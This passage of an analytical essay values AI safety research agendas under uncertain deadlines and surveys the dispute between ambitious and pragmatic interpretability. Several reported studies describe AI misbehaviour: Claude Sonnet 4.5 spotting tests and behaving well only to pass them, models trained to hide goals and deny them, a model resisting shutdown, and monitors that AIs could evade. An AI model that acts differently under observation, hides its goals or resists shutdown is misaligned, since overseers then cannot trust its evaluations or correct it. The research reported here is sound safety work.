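Suppose a monitor halves a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe for three years, until AIs learn to evade it. The risk over those three years falls from 5.9% to 3.0%. Someone who asks only whether the monitor works in the limit would value it at zero.

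Limit cases still help find flaws in a proposal, and they deserve more weight if one AI is likely to become far more capable than anything that could check it. A monitor might then only delay a catastrophe, but the delay would still have value because it would give slower research agendas more time.

### When partial successes add up

One model of how humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe has three pillars: technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination among those who could deploy dangerous AI. Success takes a total of 100 points, which could come as 33, 33 and 34 from the three pillars, or as 90 from one and 5 from each of the others.

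In this model, technical research that finishes late can still partly succeed. Researchers might find a solution a year after companies become able to build an unaligned AGI, and humanity would survive if the companies waited for it. Slow will probably be late, so its value depends heavily on the other two pillars. If those pillars delayed deployment by three years, Slow's binary value would rise from 0.50 to 0.91. Fast would then be certain to finish and worth 1 unit, so Slow would need a delay of about three and a half years to match it.

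Progress on one pillar can also help another. A reliable way to read an AI's intentions might add 60 technical points, and then 60 more by making deployment decisions very easy. Unfinished research can have a smaller effect of this kind. Carlsmith notes that alignment research could produce evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in time, which would give people a reason to hold back.

The points are only an illustration, and it is unclear what would count as half a success at coordination. The pillars tend to succeed or fail together, because a more competent world would do better at all three. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore give the wrong answer.

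Partial successes add up in this model, but the final outcome is still all or nothing. The model assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so 99 points are no better than 20. An agenda that contributes 10 points changes the outcome only if everything else adds up to at least 90 but less than 100.

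## When success depends on a threshold of unknown height

If only the final outcome matters, and safety requires a certain total amount of research from everyone, then an agenda has no fixed value. Its research matters only if it helps the total reach that threshold before the deadline. The ranking of Slow and Fast therefore depends on how high the threshold is and how sure anyone can be about it.

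### A threshold of known height

Suppose safety needs exactly 10 units of research, nobody else contributes any, and 9 units are as useless as none. As before, the figures are illustrative, and the deadline has a constant hazard and a mean of five years. Fast's team finishes a one-unit project every two years, so it reaches 10 units in year 20. Its chance of doing so before the deadline is e^(−4), or 1.8%. Slow delivers all 10 units in year 15, with a chance of e^(−3), or 5.0%, so Slow is 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

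This reverses the binary ranking by project, in which the Fast series was worth 2.03 units and the Slow series 0.50. Fast's first five projects supply 1.76 of its units, but five projects alone achieve nothing when the threshold is 10.

However, a small change in the number of missing units can undo the reversal. If other teams have done some of the work and only 7 units are missing, Fast's team supplies them by year 14 and ranks first. Slow ranks first if 8, 9 or 10 units are missing. If 11 are missing, Slow's team needs a second agenda, which takes until year 30, while Fast's team finishes in year 22.

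A little uncertainty about the threshold's height has the same effect. If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 7 to 13, Slow has a 2.8% chance of success and the Fast series has 2.5%. If the range is 6 to 14, Slow has 2.8% and the Fast series has 3.0%. So a planner who ranks Slow first because of a threshold at 10 has to know its height to within about three units.

### A threshold that could lie anywhere

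Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, with every height equally likely. Each unit of research then has the same 1% chance of being the one that reaches it, so the chance of success is the expected number of units divided by 100. That is 0.5% for Slow and 2.0% for the Fast series. This restores the ranking by project.

The outcome curve G, which gives the chance of a good outcome for each amount of research, is still a step in reality, but it becomes a slope for someone who doesn't know where the step is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) starts from the same idea, a problem that people solve completely once they have spent resources D and not at all before that. It covers problems where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D, which roughly means that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability.

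For such problems, the post suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If D lies between x and y, the chance of success after spending z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the threshold can lie anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. Slow then has a 1.2% chance of success and the Fast series 6.1%, so Fast leads by a factor of five instead of four. Under this rule, the early units add the most to the chance of success, and Fast completes them sooner.

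Most agendas are small parts of a larger field. Suppose other teams have already contributed 100 units without success, so the threshold must be between 100 and 10,000. Ten more units then have a 2.1% chance of reaching it, and one more unit has a 0.22% chance, so the ten units are worth almost ten times as much as the one. The project-level comparison is a good approximation when the field is much larger than an agenda and nobody knows how much work remains.

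Uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower the value of an agenda. Someone certain that the threshold is 105 units would credit a ten-unit agenda with the whole success, and someone certain that it is 200 would give it no credit. Both valuations would be far off if nobody knows the threshold.

The even spread doesn't hold when something is known about one end of the range. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort and a part of unknown difficulty. No smaller effort can succeed, and the probability may be concentrated just above 1,000. Alignment would be similar if it required years of routine testing regardless of theoretical progress. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. If there is only a 60% chance that it does, every figure falls to 60% of its value.

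A field that has worked for years without success learns something about the threshold, but it can't be sure whether the problem is hard or its approaches were flawed. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who can invent new approaches at a cost or put more effort into old ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one succeeds faster if the problem is easy. When the difficulty is known, the best plan never returns to an abandoned approach, but when it is unknown, the best plan alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. This is because each failure elsewhere is evidence that the problem is hard, so an old approach may have needed more time.

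Wu discounts later success at a constant rate, which affects the value of success in the same way as a deadline with a constant hazard. The result is therefore relevant to agendas like Slow. Ten years without a theory of trustworthy agents is weaker evidence against the approach if the other approaches have also failed.

### Measuring progress in log-odds

People who disagree about the threshold can still agree about progress towards it if they measure that progress in log-odds of success. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and lower chances have negative log-odds.

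In April 2022, Yudkowsky suggested judging work on AI risk by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. He thought the chance was so close to zero that even doubling it would look like no change. Paul Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's claims about the world but liked this measure.

Someone else who commented on Yudkowsky's proposal gave a simple model in which it works. Suppose humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research is above some threshold t. Nobody knows what the quality will be, but it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Let μ be the centre of the curve and s its spread. Then

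chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − t)/s)).

Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives odds of e^((μ − t)/s), so the log-odds are (μ − t)/s. Research that raises μ by one unit therefore adds 1/s to the log-odds whatever the value of t, so a pessimist who expects a high threshold and an optimist who expects a low one will calculate the same gain in log-odds.

The result is exact only for the logistic curve. If quality follows a normal distribution instead, a small improvement adds about twice as much to the log-odds when the chance of success is 0.13% as when it is 50%. The result also requires both people to accept the same s.

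Christiano's example used a 20% risk of doom for himself and 99% for Yudkowsky. Suppose researchers make a spectacular advance on a problem that both consider central. Christiano's risk might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say that the advance halved the risk, and Yudkowsky that it cut the risk by 1%. But the odds of success rise from 4 to 9 for Christiano, a factor of 2.25, and from 1/99 to 2/98 for Yudkowsky, a factor of 2.02. So the two nearly agree about how good the advance was and disagree mainly about how bad things were to begin with.

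A combination lock shows the same thing. Two people try to open one in the dark and can't tell how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3. One thinks there are three dials, so a random guess now has a 1 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 1,000. The other thinks there are ten, so the chance has gone from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion. They agree that the chance has risen tenfold, which is 3.3 bits of progress, although one thinks 6.6 bits remain and the other thinks 29.9 do.

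Agreement is harder to reach for alignment than in the lock example, where nobody doubts that the first digit is part of the combination. Many pessimists think most work on today's models won't carry over to superintelligence. They would say a result from such work adds nothing to the log-odds, so measuring progress in log-odds can't settle that dispute.

### The objection to maximising log-odds

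Log-odds are useful for measuring progress, but people want a high chance of survival, and maximising average log-odds can lower that chance. Suppose the choice is between a fixed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss that leaves the chance at either 0.1% or 1%. The toss is better, since it gives 0.55% on average. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would choose the fixed 0.5%.

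Someone who maximises average log-odds would also avoid information. Suppose the chance of success is 0.55%, averaged over two possible worlds, and they could find out for free which world they are in. Finding out can't hurt, because the average chance stays at 0.55%. But it would lower the average log-odds, so they would refuse.

One reply is that log-odds are a good short-term guide for someone who expects many more opportunities. A gambler who can bet many times shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because a loss would end the game. The gambler does better with small, reliable gains that build on one another. Similarly, people at the bottom of the success curve could aim for gains in log-odds until they reach the steep part, and then measure progress in percentage points.

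This reply is reasonable for a whole field over decades, but a deadline weakens it because there may not be many more rounds. It also double-counts. Someone who expects the field to keep gaining log-odds should already have included those gains in their estimate of the chance of survival, so only the gains that depend on today's choice are left to compare.

### The starting chance

Suppose one project is certain to add 1 to the log-odds of success, while another has a 10% chance of adding 10 and otherwise adds nothing. Both add 1 on average, so they are equal when judged by expected gain in log-odds.

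If the chance of success starts at 1%, the certain gain raises it to 2.7% and the gamble raises it to 10.9%. If it starts at 50%, the certain gain raises it to 73% and the gamble raises it to only 55%. The gamble does worse from 50% because the chance can rise by at most 50 points, and a fraction of the gamble's 10 units is enough to gain most of those points. The two options are equally good at a starting chance of about 6.5%.

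When the starting chance of success is low, the gamble's 10% chance of working matters less than it might seem. From a starting chance of 1%, the gamble beats the certain gain if it has more than a 1.7% chance of working, while from 50% it would need 46%. But people who propose bold projects usually overestimate them. Yudkowsky warns that in a new and difficult field, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance in real life. If a bold project's real chance is below 1.7%, it is worse than the certain gain even from a starting chance of 1%.

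*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, treats being at the bottom of the logistic curve as a reason to give up on a project. An investor wants a security expert to raise a badly led company's chance of building safe drones from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that good advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, a fivefold gain that still leaves almost no chance of success. If the project had started at 15%, it would have made sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold gain in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

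The same comparison can include the deadline. We further assume that each unit of value in the running example adds 1 to the log-odds. Slow adds 10 in year 15 if the deadline has not arrived, and the Fast series adds 1 every two years. The table shows the resulting chance of success with a mean deadline of five years.

| Chance of success with neither agenda | With Slow | With the Fast series |
|---|---|---|
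| 0.01% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75.2% |

Slow ranks first only if the starting chance of survival is below about 0.03%. At 1%, the Fast series adds three times as much as Slow, and at 50% it adds ten times as much. Slow does worse here than the bold project did because it has only a 5% chance of finishing and because Fast's team keeps adding to its gains. Someone who defends Slow because humanity is nearly doomed therefore has to believe that the chance of survival is no more than a few in ten thousand.

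### When the starting chance is itself uncertain

A person who says "50%" may mean that the outcome could go either way, or that it is already settled and they don't know how. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) separates the two with a model of hidden difficulty. One unit of effort shifts the log-odds by α, whatever the true chance p. The gain in probability is then

α × p × (1 − p),

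which is largest at p = 50% and close to zero at either end. If p is uncertain, the expected gain is α times [m × (1 − m) − the variance of p], where m is the average of p. For a given average, uncertainty about the true chance always lowers the value of a small effort.

If someone is sure that p is 50%, the bracket equals 0.25. If they instead think p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50% but the bracket falls to 0.0099, about a 25th as much. Milder uncertainty reduces it less. Forethought is extremely unsure about the chance that humanity reaches a very good future. When it applied the formula to that chance, it found a reduction of about 60%.

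The formula only covers small efforts, and large ones behave differently. Suppose a person choosing between the same two projects thinks the chance of success is either 1% or 99%, with an average of 50%. The certain gain of 1 raises that average to 51.2%, and the gamble raises it to 55.0%, as it did when the chance was definitely 50%. The gamble was much worse than the certain gain in that earlier case, but here it adds about four times as much, even though the average chance is the same.

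A funder who asks colleagues for a single probability of doom doesn't learn enough to choose between a bold agenda and a safe one. The funder also needs to know how much weight they give to probabilities near zero, near one, and in between.

Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, and that each additional unit of effort may shift the log-odds by less than the one before. α may also be larger in one kind of world than another. If the first unit of effort on a hopeless problem achieves nothing, the gain from the bold project in that world may also be zero.

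### A spending model with an S-shaped outcome

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most developed attempt to plan around an outcome curve. Cook and Corlouer modeled how fast a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk should spend it. Saved money grows with interest, and spent money goes to research or to influence over AI developers.

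Research accumulates as a stock R. In the simplest version of the model, it grows each year by the amount spent raised to the power 0.3. Doubling a year's spending then yields 1.23 times as much research, so spreading money over many years buys more than spending it all at once. Influence also accumulates but fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and competition makes it more expensive. The two stocks combine into a single number called preparedness, P, and the chance of a good outcome if AGI arrives at that moment is the logistic function

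Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀))),

where P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder wants the highest average of Q over all possible arrival dates, each weighted by its probability and by a small discount for other catastrophes. This is the same kind of average as the one used here to value an agenda.

The technical description misprints Q as 1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)), which should be 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀))). The printed expression is always greater than 1 and falls as preparedness rises. The page gives the correct form in a simplified version of the model.

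Cook and Corlouer called the problem easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium if the chance was 10%, and hard if it was 4%. They used a flatter curve for harder cases. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year.

| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
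| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The paper's figures for the hard cases differ slightly between passages, but the pattern is clear. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near and to save if it is far off. Someone who can't reach the steep part of the curve soon does better to let the money grow and reach it later, but a median AGI date of 2030 leaves too little time for that. Less money has the same effect as a harder problem. Cutting the starting budget to a tenth lowered the chance of success from 32% to 9%.

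Sometimes the best plan in the model is to "wager" on long timelines by saving even though AGI will probably arrive soon. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives immediately, the median arrival is 2030 and the discount rate is low. The wager also requires that the funder could reach the steep part of the success curve within a few decades, and that influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. They found this combination to be rare. If the funder would stay on the flat part this century whatever they did, the best plan was to spend at a steadier rate.

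Supporters of Slow often make a similar wager when they plan for worlds where the deadline is late. The model suggests that this is right only for someone near the bottom of the curve with a realistic way up. Yudkowsky warns that people who assume something convenient because "otherwise we're doomed anyway" rarely do it only once. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of existing.

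The numbers in the table are out of date. In October 2022, a median of 2030 was the short-timeline case, and Cook and Corlouer cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus with a median of 2040. The November 2026 forecasts put the arrival of AI that can replace top researchers in 2027, earlier than any date in the table. The estimate of available money also predates the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the largest donors Cook and Corlouer counted.

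The structure of the model has lasted better, but it has one important gap. Research spending adds to the stock as soon as it happens, so every unfinished project already counts. The payoff is S-shaped for the outcome but graded for each project. The model therefore can't represent an agenda that delivers nothing until year 15, and using the table to support one would be a mistake. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer thought was probably its biggest weakness.

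### How far along is alignment?

Researchers disagree as much about the starting point as about the deadline. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports two changes of mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, since developers can fail many times and learn from it. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

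Other researchers working on frontier AI think the hardest part is still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that the real test is overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7% with strong international coordination and much more safety work. If so, more effort would greatly improve the odds of success. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't make their systems "millions of times safer" without regulation.

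*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026) tries to gauge how far away the threshold is by having AI models estimate how many person-years different problems had taken. The estimates were 15,000–30,000 for two centuries of work on steam engine safety and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. Alignment had so far received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of 10,000. After 10,000 person-years, steam engine safety was close to done, while rocket engineers had only captured German missiles and plans for better ones.

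Dearnaley thinks alignment is somewhere between the two. He guesses that the field is about 10% done, perhaps 20% if we leave out the laborious detail work that AI could help with, and certainly not 40%. His guess rests partly on his view that large language models have turned out easier to align than the systems people worried about earlier.

His figures allow a rough calculation if the amount of work required is fixed and only finishing counts. He puts the field's growth at about 20% a year, so the total work done will be about two and a half times as large in five years. That would raise the completed share from 10% to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. He wants growth of 50% a year, which would multiply the total by four over the same period. If the same growth continues until the work is complete, the chances of beating a deadline with a constant hazard are as follows.

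| Share done now | Growth per year | Years to finish | Chance, mean of 5 years | Chance, mean of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 12.6 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.8 | 17% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 7.5 | 22% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.7 | 32% | 5.9% |

When the mean time to the deadline is five years, faster growth helps more than learning that the field is twice as far along. When it is two years, the chances of success are poor in every row unless AI speeds up the research.

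Dearnaley's own comparisons make the fixed total doubtful, because the plausible range runs from just above the work already done to the size of the Apollo programme, a factor of 350. If the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, as the Global Priorities Project suggests, the field has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold within five years at 20% growth, and a 24% chance at 50% growth. Those figures assume that more people means more progress. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough that only a few researchers are looking for, person-years are the wrong unit for measuring progress. Dearnaley considers that unlikely but can't rule it out.

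A funder can act without resolving this disagreement. Suppose they must choose between a certain gain of 1 in log-odds and a 10% chance of gaining 10. If Dalrymple is right and the chance of survival is about 93.5%, the certain gain adds 4.0 percentage points and the gamble adds 0.65 on average. If the pessimists are right and the chance is 1%, the certain gain adds 1.7 points and the gamble adds 9.9. Between these two views, the gamble is better for a funder who gives the pessimists more than about a 29% chance of being right. A funder who thinks the chance of survival is probably somewhere in between, as Greenblatt's view suggests, should take the certain gain.

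## The dispute over ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers face a choice much like the one between Slow and Fast. Some want to understand neural networks completely, which could take ten years and may be impossible. Others build partial tools that developers can use now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the first goal to the second and published its reasons. Some of the dates and claims about value that the payoff model needs come from the debate that followed.

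Developers train a neural network on a great deal of data rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, that turn a prompt into an answer through simple arithmetic. The intermediate results are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. The survey describes six orientations within the field, including the two in this dispute.

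Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer the whole network. Pragmatic interpretability accepts partial understanding and judges a tool by whether it helps with a safety task that researchers can test today. Three tools come up repeatedly:

- A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as "this request is harmful", in the activations.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to strengthen or weaken a concept.
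- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each feature matches an idea a person can name.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and kept reducing their error in reproducing a model's activations, but it learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful until it tried them on practical tasks. Some error remained no matter how large the autoencoders became. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it harder to test what that part does.

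The team also thinks there is now more to study, because recent models show worrying behaviour that earlier ones didn't. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might have contained something that caused misbehaviour, but doesn't think it did.

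The other reason is that the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it especially values work that pays off within two to five, in case artificial general intelligence arrives that soon. It calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" but argues that the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good by working on practical tasks.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already said in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a "low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to seeing a "high chance this is a medium big deal". He cited probes that detect harmful requests even when a trick in the prompt gets the model to comply. The probes use little enough compute to run on every request, though few people have yet tried to fool them.

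Each of Nanda's phrases combines a probability with an amount of value, so neither is a payoff curve, but his surrounding remarks suggest one for each. He had hoped researchers would understand enough of a model to guarantee that it wasn't deceiving anyone. That payoff is close to binary because, as Wiblin put it to him in the interview, deception could be in the last 10% or 1% that nobody understands. The "medium big deal" has a graded payoff because each tool helps as soon as it works. Wiblin's summary suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through.

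Nanda therefore still treats the payoff from the guarantee as nearly binary and the payoff from the tools as graded. He has lowered his estimate of the chance of getting the guarantee, and no longer expects interpretability or anything else to provide it.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious program in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days after Google DeepMind's post. He compares using partial tools to finding a bug by printing a program's variables one at a time, where each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects dangerous AI to look very different from today's models, and argues that someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

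Gao's main evidence is an experiment from the month before. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so a person might be able to trace them.

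They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

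The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to make errors, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because it concerned inputs they hadn't used to find it.

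Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same patterns in larger ones. They also suggest linking a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. But they acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

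A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of individual nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained, far more than in ordinary models. This helps with Gao's goal of an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, which he thinks would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. It does not yet reduce the compute that sparse models need.

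### Should practical tasks guide the research?

Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected to choosing research by its expected effect. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will help. He gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would benefit the world, especially before they had the theories, and said a ten-year limit would have made things worse.

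If Ngo is right, any table of milestones undervalues curiosity-driven work, since nobody can list results that nobody has thought of. The work would look binary only because researchers have not yet identified its intermediate results. But the same reasoning would support any open-ended project, including the many that produce nothing useful. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

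A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a different complaint, that researchers who work with a model's internals do extra work and then have to compete on practical tasks with people who only write prompts. Work that teaches something about the model but doesn't improve a score gets dropped, and higher scores become the only progress anyone recognises. The post's example is the natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. It can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words.

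Tasks that test understanding partly answer this complaint. Google DeepMind recommends such tasks, including finding a model's hidden goal and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The complaint is stronger against tasks that reward only control. Researchers learned little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test from the vector that worked on that model.

### Do partial tools beat simpler ones?

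The value of a partial result is what it adds to the methods people would use without it. Several experiments have measured this, and the results for the more elaborate tools were mostly discouraging.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, compared probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe did best on validation data, then repeated the choice with probes built on sparse autoencoders added. The sparse autoencoder probes did best on validation data for 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on unseen data. They gave no average advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, where Google DeepMind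 had expected them to do better.

Tools for examining a model's internals might still help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. Nanda's favourite evidence is a contest in which teams searched for a hidden goal that Anthropic had trained into a model. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. Google DeepMind cautions that the teams also had the training data, so part of the task was clever text search.

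A larger test gave smaller gains. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 52 to 58% of the time with tools that had another AI write many varied prompts. Tools that used the model's internals raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier types of model, but did almost nothing on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type.

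*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the value of interpretability tools depends on the model's honesty. The study trained 720 small models to make decisions by a hidden rule. Some explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently gave a false one. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the answer improved the auditor's predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools gave no reliable benefit. Partial understanding may therefore become more valuable as models become less honest, even if it adds little now.

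Researchers planted all of these behaviours, and how they did so can change the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used medical models with a planted bias. All three internal tools helped the auditor find a bias about race, but steering made a bias about age harder to find.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore used behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Another AI then predicted whether each of many such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave it no advantage over reading the conversation, across two models under study and three families of AI predictor. The tools' outputs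 usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but those of the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

That experiment excluded steering because changing the model's activations is too close to running the test itself, so it doesn't contradict the Sonnet 4.5 result. Together, the experiments support giving credit to internal tools that take little effort to use, such as probes and steering vectors, and much less credit to elaborate partial descriptions of a network. They don't test the value of complete understanding, but they make it harder to argue that a half-finished reverse-engineering program already delivers half the value of a finished one.

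Jacob Steinhardt proposes a middle course in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, while the ambitious program is indirect and perhaps impossible. He would train an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting the model's behavior from its activations. The assistant would have to pass what it learns through a short list of concepts that people can read. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, and people could use each version, so its payoff would be graded.

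Karvonen and colleagues found some support for this kind of training. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour got better at it, including on types of prompt not used in the training. But the tools that failed in their study included two that AI developers had also trained to describe activations, so training alone doesn't guarantee a useful assistant.

### Milestones for both programs

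The table gives each program a set of milestones. The ten-year date for full understanding comes from a commenter on Gao's post, who called an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". The pragmatic milestones fall within the five years that Google DeepMind particularly values. An "incredibly big deal" is worth 100 units in total and a "medium big deal" 10. These values, the chances and the other dates are illustrative.

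| Program | Milestone | Year | Value added | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | A model like GPT-1 fully understood | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Ambitious | A model like GPT-2 fully understood | 5 | 2 | 30% |
| Ambitious | One dangerous behaviour of a frontier model fully explained | 7 | 10 | 20% |
| Ambitious | A whole frontier model understood | 10 | 87 | 10% |
| Pragmatic | Probes and steering in routine use | 1 | 2 | 90% |
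| Pragmatic | Reliable ways to find out why a model misbehaved | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| Pragmatic | Tools that work on models that hide their reasoning | 5 | 5 | 40% |

Each milestone contributes its value times its chance of success times the chance that the deadline has not yet arrived. With a constant hazard and a mean deadline of five years, the last ambitious milestone contributes 87 × 0.10 × 0.135 = 1.18 units.

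| What counts | No deadline | Mean of 5 years | Mean of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, only full understanding | 10.0 | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| Ambitious, every milestone | 11.8 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| Pragmatic, only the complete set of tools | 4.0 | 1.47 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic, every milestone | 5.9 | 3.36 | 1.72 |

Without a deadline, the ambitious program is worth about twice as much as the pragmatic one, which fits Nanda's view that the ambitious program was right to try. With a mean deadline of five years, the two are worth nearly the same if only complete results count, but the pragmatic program is clearly worth more if every milestone counts. The ambitious program gains less from partial credit because it reaches only 13% of its full value by year 7.

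The experiments could reduce the pragmatic program's lead. Nanda's team once investigated why a model resisted being shut down. They read its written reasoning, changed the prompt, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If people without interpretability skills would find such explanations anyway, the year-3 milestone adds nothing, and the pragmatic program falls to 2.21, about level with the ambitious one.

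### What the two sides disagree about

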